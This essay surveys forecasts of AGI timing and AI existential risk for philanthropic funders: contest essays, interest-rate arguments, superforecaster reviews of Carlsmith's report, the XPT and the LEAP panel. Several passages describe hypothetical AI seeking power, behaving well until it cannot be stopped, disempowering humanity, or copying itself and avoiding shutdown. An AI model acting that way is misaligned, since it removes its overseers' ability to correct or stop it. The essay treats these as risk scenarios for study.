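Many readers thought the essay had shown only that investors weren't thinking about AGI. Daniel Eth found this "unbelievably obvious" even without looking at interest rates, and Geoffrey Miller doubted that markets could price superintelligence when they could barely price cryptocurrencies. Chow and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection by arguing that every profitable trade depends on seeing something others have missed. They also named two investors who did expect AGI, Cathie Wood and Masayoshi Son. But a few prominent investors may not have enough money to move the price of government debt.

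The trader may also get little use from the winnings, because if AGI arrives as predicted, the trader is either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. The trade pays only if other investors change their minds first, which Chow and colleagues thought likely unless AI took over almost overnight. Borrowing, they noted, avoids this problem. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5. On this reasoning, a funder that expects AGI much sooner than lenders do should borrow and spend the money on AI safety now. Eth wrote that it would be interesting to know whether the essay had led Open Philanthropy to borrow.

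Matthew Barnett disputed the first premise instead, arguing that news of AGI might make people want to invest more, because they hope to live longer or fear being left behind by those who own the new technology. More saving would push interest rates down. If so, rates could stay low even while investors expected AGI soon, and a person could believe in both efficient markets and early AGI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related difficulty, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of today's goods makes a future dollar less useful, but a new treatment that adds decades of life could make it more useful.

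#### Evidence since the contest

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic version of the argument, added inflation forecasts from 89 countries and again found that expecting higher growth raises long-term real rates. That supports the first premise for ordinary growth, but AGI may be different, and economists have since built models with the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents one in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero.

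*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields changed around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median Metaculus date for AGI had moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around the releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner.

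This is the opposite of what the essay's first premise would suggest, if investors read the news as Metaculus forecasters did. In a standard model, the falls mean that an average release lowered either expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. For example, AI might shift wealth towards people who save more, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but the result suggests that investors take AI seriously. It also makes a low interest rate harder to read as a forecast against AGI.

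American real rates have risen since the end of 2022, when the 10-year and 30-year rates were both 1.6%. In August 2026 the 30-year rate was around 3%, near an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The 10-year rate had reached 2.95% by December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If expectations of AGI explained the whole rise of about 1.4 points in the 30-year rate, the essay's model would imply a somewhat more than 20% chance of AGI within twenty years.

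They probably explain much less. Investors told Robertson that heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies was a leading cause, and a company's borrowing can push up rates even if lenders aren't considering AGI. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). That is about 0.3 of the 1.4-point rise, less than the model predicts for a 10% chance by 2043. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell that November.

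### An entry far below the panel's range

The contest also attracted Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the chance was only 0.4%. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
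| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
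| All ten | 0.4% |

To accept this figure, even the panelist at 10% would have had to divide their odds by about 28, and the one at 45% by about 200. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that telling the judges they were wrong "may be a poor way to win an essay contest", and they didn't win. If the essay had persuaded Beckstead a year earlier, it would have qualified for $1.5 million.

They also acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They defended the method by saying that the steps were general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they had estimated each probability as if the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assumed a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's. For the answer to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would have to average about 79% instead of 58%, which they thought unreasonable.

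Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the contest's definition to require AI already at work throughout the economy, so they included steps for robots and mass production of chips. Without those two steps, their answer would be about 1.4%. A larger weakness is that 0.4% leaves almost no room for a mistake in the list of steps. If they gave even a 10% chance to the list being wrong, and used Beckstead's 20% in that case, their overall answer would be 2.4%, six times as high.

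### The award to the XPT

Along with the winners, Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The award was 50% larger than a first prize and was for forecasts from many people rather than one author's argument.

Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022, after the tournament ended and before the report came out, it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The extra $75,000 therefore made little difference to the institute. The award mainly showed publicly that Open Philanthropy took the forecasts seriously, though not that it had adopted them.

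### Whether anyone changed their mind

In the first comment on the results, Chris Leong asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its views. He wrote that, judging by the winning essays, it seemed less worried about AI, but he could not tell by how much. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view and that even the judges had not changed theirs "a ton". The judges had sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview, so it was natural that the winners were more sceptical than its staff.

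This is a fair warning against reading the list of winners as a forecast, but it doesn't quite match the rules, which asked for anything that changed a judge's beliefs about AGI arriving by 2043 or about its danger. An argument for more worry could qualify as easily as one for less. At least one entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, argued for earlier AGI. Sanders had also expected three winners on each question, although the rules never promised this, and was disappointed that five of the six winners were about risk.

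Another commenter, ShayBenMoshe, asked if any essay had informed a panelist in one of the three ways the rules described. The thread contains no answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, complained that readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He expected most of the effort by authors and judges to go to waste as a result. Schukraft had said only that the judges found some arguments in the winning essays much more convincing than others, and that they had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they didn't accept.

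Outsiders would have learned more from a win in a contest with thresholds. If the Future Fund had paid $500,000 for moving Beckstead from 15% to 35%, everyone would have known his old credence, his new one and which essay changed his mind, though they would still have had to trust that he reported both credences honestly. They might also have learned nothing about an essay that moved him to 30%, short of the threshold, even though that change could have affected his grants.

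Open Philanthropy's panel could reward that kind of shift, but it published its credences only as a range, and only before the contest. A second range after the contest might still have hidden a large change. Suppose five panelists put AGI by 2043 at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and the middle three fall to 11%, 12% and 15%. The median drops from 20% to 12%, but the range is still 10% to 45%. Publishing each panelist's credence anonymously, before and after the contest, would have shown such a change.

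Outsiders can at least check that the winners were paid. Open Philanthropy promised six prizes of fixed size, and Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records a $225,000 award to the six winners that August. By contrast, under the Future Fund's rules, all the threshold prizes could have gone unclaimed even if FTX had survived.

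## What funders do when forecasters disagree with them

In spring 2023, while people were writing essays for Open Philanthropy's contest, a panel of superforecasters was finishing a more direct check on the funder's thinking. They had put their own probability on each step of the argument in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and was paying for the review. The panel's overall probability was a fifth of the one he had published. He moved his estimate somewhat towards theirs and explained why he would not move it further.

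### The review of Carlsmith's report

The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and agreed to pay Good Judgment $231,000. Open Philanthropy rarely publishes pages about such contracts, so it may have commissioned other forecasts that outsiders have never seen.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, gave their first answers in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

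*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the danger into six premises. Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would do for it | 65% | 80% |
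| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some of this AI seeks power in unintended ways and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
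| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith wanted readers to hold these numbers "very lightly", partly because he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. By the time the panel began, he had raised his total to above 10%. His estimate in 2023 was therefore at least ten times the panel's, although comparisons usually use his earlier 5%.

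The panel was more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, and their estimates for the first four combined are close. Carlsmith's figures give a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and the panel's give about 10%. A 10% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, so a funder that accepted all the panel's numbers would still have a reason to pay for AI safety, even if it ignored extinction.

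Most of the disagreement is about what people would do after such a disaster. Carlsmith's report describes how companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign treaties, and a frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban on some systems. He thought these responses could well be enough, but they could fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from early accidents, if careful developers lost business to careless ones, or if AI systems behaved well until nobody could stop them. He put the chance of such a disaster leading to permanent disempowerment at 40%, and the panel put it at 5%.

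The last premise is largely a moral question, and Carlsmith said this made him less inclined to defer to the panel on it. Someone who thinks AI might run the future well could accept that humans would permanently lose power but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Replacing the panel's 40% for this premise with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of the panel's probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so ethics explains a small part of the gap.

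#### Why the panel's answer was 1% and not 0.2%

The 0.2% is the product of six medians, and a different forecaster can supply the median at each step, so possibly no one on the panel believed the total. For example, one forecaster might give two premises 90% and 5%, a second might give them 5% and 90%, and a third might give both 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's own numbers gives 4.5%, 4.5% and 1%, so the median total is 4.5%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

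The error can also go the other way. In the September round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, while the median overall answer was 0.3%.

Some forecasters also gave overall answers far above the product of their six step probabilities. One said 15% when the six multiply to 0.4%, and another said 5% when they multiply to 0.007%. The survey included a question about such differences because critics think splitting an argument into many steps pushes the total down. People may forget to assume the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid probabilities close to 100%. But most of the September panel seem to have just multiplied. The direct 1% is the better summary of what the panel believed, because it comes from their answers to the overall question.

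The 1% figure doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In September, five of the 21 gave at least 5%, Carlsmith's original figure. Among the 18 who gave a single number, the mean was 2.6%, nearly ten times the median. A funder that trusted each forecaster equally and wanted an expected value would have a good case for using the mean.

#### The Future Fund's questions, answered by superforecasters

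The panel also answered the questions behind the Future Fund's prize, with one change: the catastrophe now had a deadline of 2200.

| Question | Beckstead, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 12% |
| AGI by 2070 | about 41% (implied) | 40% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% |
| Catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 6% |

Beckstead and the panel of superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts for dates after 2043, but the panel put the probability of catastrophe below 7%. The Future Fund had offered $500,000 for an essay that moved Beckstead's own estimate below that threshold, so an essay that persuaded him to adopt the panel's estimate would have won if the fund had survived.

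Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200. That is higher than the panel's 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but it covers another 130 years and any loss of control. The panel's 80% for Carlsmith's powerful planning systems by 2070 is harder to reconcile with its 40% for AGI. AGI is more demanding, since it has to replace human labour cheaply across the economy, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that this justified such a large difference.

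### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger group had already split in a similar way. The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, had 59 questions and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued again and submitted new forecasts.

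The organisers offered money for accuracy and for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions scored best. This gives people a reason to think hard about questions that won't resolve in their lifetime. But a high score only shows that a participant knows what the other forecasters believe, and the whole group could be wrong.

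The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

In both groups, people who did well on reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. That would count against the experts if the score measured good judgement. However, superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent years comparing forecasts, so they may just know one another's opinions.

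Timing accounts for some of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and experts gave 6% and 7%. The experts' figure for 2200 is a little over twice the superforecasters', compared with about eight times in the table.

For a funder, the most important question in the tournament was where to put more money. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and the largest share of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters' choice is surprising, because they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). They may have thought AI was more neglected, or cared more about extinction, which they considered about five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. When asked at the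 end how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing yet on such risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. So a funder could accept the superforecasters' probabilities and still give additional money to AI safety.

#### Complaints about the discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Several participants blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. Another doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed well in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third said that their group barely argued and that most superforecasters never engaged with the case for AI risk in depth. Some answers were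 also careless, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One participant, however, found that the best discussions came in the later stages.

With 59 questions to answer, even diligent participants could give AI only part of their attention. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

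Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggest another reason for the stalemate. Participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear of being proved wrong in their lifetimes. If they had been weighing evidence impartially, four months of discussion should have changed their forecasts. In support of this explanation, the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

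### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the complaint about shallow discussion in April and May 2023, using fewer people and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

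For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to one another, talked on video calls and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried expert spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
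| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

This closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but much less of it in odds. The worried experts' odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times as high at the end. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

The institute had hoped the two sides would disagree about what would happen by 2030, since events could then settle the argument. Participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the forecasters expected the answer to such a crux to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

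This is because the sceptics thought this finding would change their view a great deal but was very unlikely. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that they gave it about a 1% chance. The finding would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while its absence would lower that probability only to about 0.09%.

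The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried experts an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried experts saw a 40% chance. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the world. The median worried expert expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

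The disagreement is as much about how fast a funder should spend as about what it should spend on, because the dates the sceptics forecast generally favour saving, while the worried experts' dates favour spending soon.

The two groups gave different dates because they reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. More discussion probably wouldn't have led them to agree. Karger points out that participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and sees no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000.

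### The case for deference

If argument doesn't bring the two sides together, a funder has to decide how much weight to give the forecasters' number simply because it is theirs. This is deference, and the case for it has four premises:

1. People who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well over decades, including on AI.
2. The superforecasters engaged with the arguments for worrying about AI and understood them.
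3. Taking the average or median of many forecasts removes individual errors.
4. People who fund AI safety, and the experts they consult, mostly chose the field because AI already worried them, so their own estimates are too high.

If all four hold, a funder should adopt a number close to the superforecasters'. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration made a related argument. The commenter thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records, this is "an extremely strong signal" that it is wrong too.

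#### Whether short-range skill carries over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Shortly before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. This criticism came from within the field, since Philip Tetlock led the research that first identified superforecasters. Carlsmith likewise was unsure how far to trust raw numbers, without arguments that persuaded him, on questions where the forecasters had less of a record.

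Forecasting skill could still carry over to some of Carlsmith's premises better than others. How hard it is to build AI that never seeks power is a technical question, but whether governments and armies would contain AI that had already done $1 trillion of damage depends partly on geopolitics, which superforecasters know well. The panel also differed most from Carlsmith on containment. But good geopolitical forecasters often start from how similar conflicts ended, and they have no past conflict between a government and an opponent smarter than any human to start from.

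The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared the XPT's short-range forecasts with what happened. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions, but that both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters.

#### Whether the forecasters engaged with the arguments

This premise is weak for the XPT as a whole, given what participants said about it. It is stronger for the Carlsmith review, where forecasters answered questions about one detailed argument and most published written reviews. It is strongest for the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the experts they disagreed with.

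Across the three projects, the sceptics who worked hardest also gave the lowest estimates of risk. This is evidence against the idea that superforecasters would become alarmed if they studied the subject. But the institute had chosen these participants for their low estimates, so the result isn't evidence that study makes people less worried.

Carlsmith read the panel's written reviews, and they didn't move him much, though he saw a weakness in this response. Much of the dispute is about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already know. These judgments are hard to explain in writing, and they may be where good forecasters have the largest advantage. If so, a forecaster could write an unimpressive review and still have a more accurate estimate than Carlsmith.

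#### What averaging removes

A crowd's average keeps any error that its members share, so its value depends on how alike their errors are. If each of n forecasters has errors of the same size, and c is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is as reliable as this many independent forecasts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

With no correlation, 80 superforecasters are worth 80 independent forecasts. With a correlation of only 0.3, they are worth about three.

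Nobody knows the real correlation, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. XPT participants read the same background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. Some participants also borrowed the structure of Carlsmith's argument and filled in their own numbers, so their forecasts were not fully independent of one another or of his.

The wording of a question can also shift everyone's answers in the same direction. In a survey of the public for the same project, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. A member of the institute's staff expected a much smaller effect on the tournament, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an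 effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

#### Whether funders are unusually worried

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* traces Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI risk to informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already publicly raised concerns about it. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He thought that nobody had clearly given the subject more thought than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, a research institute, all of whom were very worried about AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

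Selection of this kind can mislead a funder even if everyone is honest. For example, 300 equally well-informed people might be split evenly between putting the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If only the 10% group goes to work on AI safety, a funder that asks people in the field will hear 10% from everyone, although the median of all 300 is 1%.

But people may also enter a field because of what they learned by studying it. Most epidemiologists worry about pandemics more than the public does, and that doesn't prove they worry too much. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned their status on short-term questions, where expecting little change is usually right, and this habit would make them slow to recognise a real break with the past. A funder therefore has a reason to distrust its own estimate, but it can't work out from this how far to lower it.

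#### What Carlsmith had already taken into account

Carlsmith's other reason for moving only somewhat was that he already knew many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. News that someone expects should change their mind less than news that surprises them. Say that a person at 10% sees an 80% chance that a panel will come out lower, and would go up to 14% if it didn't. A lower result can then take them down only to 9%, because

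0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%.

Having expected a panel to disagree is a fair reason for changing one's estimate only slightly, if the expected gap was about as large as the actual one. A slightly lower panel estimate is much less surprising than one ten times lower. Carlsmith thought he would have predicted lower numbers, but he never wrote down a forecast of the panel's answer, so nobody can check how much he had already taken into account.

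He did accept that the panel's numbers should make him a little less worried, since higher numbers would have made him more worried. He became "somewhat more skeptical" of his own reasoning because of the review, the XPT, and the fact that markets and academic economists don't seem to expect explosive growth from AI. He didn't give a new probability. He was speaking for himself, and Open Philanthropy's page about the contract gives no official response to the panel's numbers.

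### Working out a compromise

A funder that finds the case for deference partly convincing could meet the forecasters halfway. One method is to average the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which treats a doubling of the odds as the same distance whether the risk is large or small. For Carlsmith's 5% and the panel's 1%:

ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94

ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) = −4.60

average = −3.77, which is a probability of about 2.3%.

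The halfway point depends on the starting point. Carlsmith's later estimate was above 10%, and averaging 10% with 1% in the same way gives 3.2%. The funder can also give the panel less than half the weight:

| Funder's own credence | Quarter weight on the panel | Half weight | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1% |

These differences could decide a grant. The health charity saves a life for $5,000, and the stronger of the two imaginary $100 million programmes beats that only if the overall probability of catastrophe is at least 2.5%. The funder would reject the programme at 2.3%, where it costs about $5,500 per life, and pay for it at 3.2%, where it costs about $3,900.

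Even the kind of average matters. The ordinary average of 5% and 1% is 3%, which is enough to fund the programme. This average is right for a funder that thinks either Carlsmith or the panel has the correct probability, with an even chance of each. Averaging the log odds makes more sense if both numbers are rough measurements of the same thing, each equally likely to be off by the same factor in either direction. A funder could defend either method, but would do well to choose one before seeing which grants it favours.

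A funder could also keep the two probabilities separate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the XPT as the best source on biological catastrophe and uses the forecasts of both groups, who disagree there too. For AI, the funder would calculate a grant's value once with each probability. The imaginary programme costs $2,500 per life at Carlsmith's 5% and $12,500 at the panel's 1%, so it beats the health charity only at 5%. A programme that removed two and a half times as much risk for the same money would match the charity even at 1%, and the funder could pay for anything better without deciding whom to believe.

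## How accurate the forecasts have proved

The case for deferring to superforecasters on catastrophe assumes that people who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well about AI over decades. Nobody can test that fully yet, but many shorter forecasts that funders paid for or cited can now be checked. Most are about benchmark scores and similar indicators. Someone can be right about those but wrong about when AGI will arrive, and even someone who is right about both can be wrong about how dangerous it will be.

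### Benchmark scores

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the XPT had resolved. AI had improved faster than either group expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
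| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. A funder who started with no preference would end up favouring the experts' view of AI progress by between 2.5 to 1 and about 65 to 1, probably nearer the lower figure. The higher figure comes from dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result, which gives ratios from 2.2 to 3.7, and multiplying the four ratios. This treats the results as independent, but they share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. The lower figure treats the four as one piece of evidence and divides the experts' average probability (24.6%) by the superforecasters' (9.7%).

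Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts seem to have expected fast progress in their own fields whether or not it came. The median climate expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters said $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

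Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. A funder that wants next year's benchmark score could therefore probably extrapolate from past scores instead of hiring a panel, but it has no comparable trend to extrapolate for catastrophe.

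Open Philanthropy had already seen the same bias in forecasts it commissioned. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 that the funder ordered from Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The forecasts showed no overall bias only because these errors cancelled out. One reading is that AI gets better at tests faster than it changes anything else. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark indicators had much to do with AI, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

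The forecasts were not very accurate either, despite prize money. On Metaculus' log score, a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Metaculus had given an earlier set of AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their forecasts averaged 1.77 and had no visible bias, though only 11 numerical questions had resolved.

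People who follow AI closely forecast its 2025 benchmark scores more accurately than its effects on the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, whom the website AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high for a programming test and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

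### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger and more regular test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In this three-year survey, the same people answer a new set of questions roughly once a month. In late summer 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

Progress overtook several of the panel's forecasts almost immediately. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Matching the 2030 forecast so early may overstate the progress, because the test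 had just 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

In spring 2026, AI progress came closer to overtaking the panel's forecasts. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The increase was more than four-fifths of what the experts had expected by December. The experts' median forecast for when a model would reach eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was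 2028. By December 2026, the best models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a looser standard than METR's 80%.

Panellists are changing their minds in the direction of the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how important 264 panellists expected AI to be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

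The Forecasting Research Institute asked about benefits in LEAP's tenth and newest wave. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes possible gains from rapid progress, including over a million fewer deaths from diseases nobody can eradicate today and ten more years of life expectancy. Those forecasts will take much longer to check than the ones about benchmarks.

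LEAP percentages can be misread. In its first results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported 23% for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert expected that share of panellists to choose the scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. The figure was not the scenario's probability, and the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid, would have answered 25%.

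#### Looking for the best AI forecasters

A list of people with good forecasting records on AI would be more useful to a funder than another median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out which panellists were most accurate on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro, then look at what they believe about other subjects. That work was still under way in 2026.

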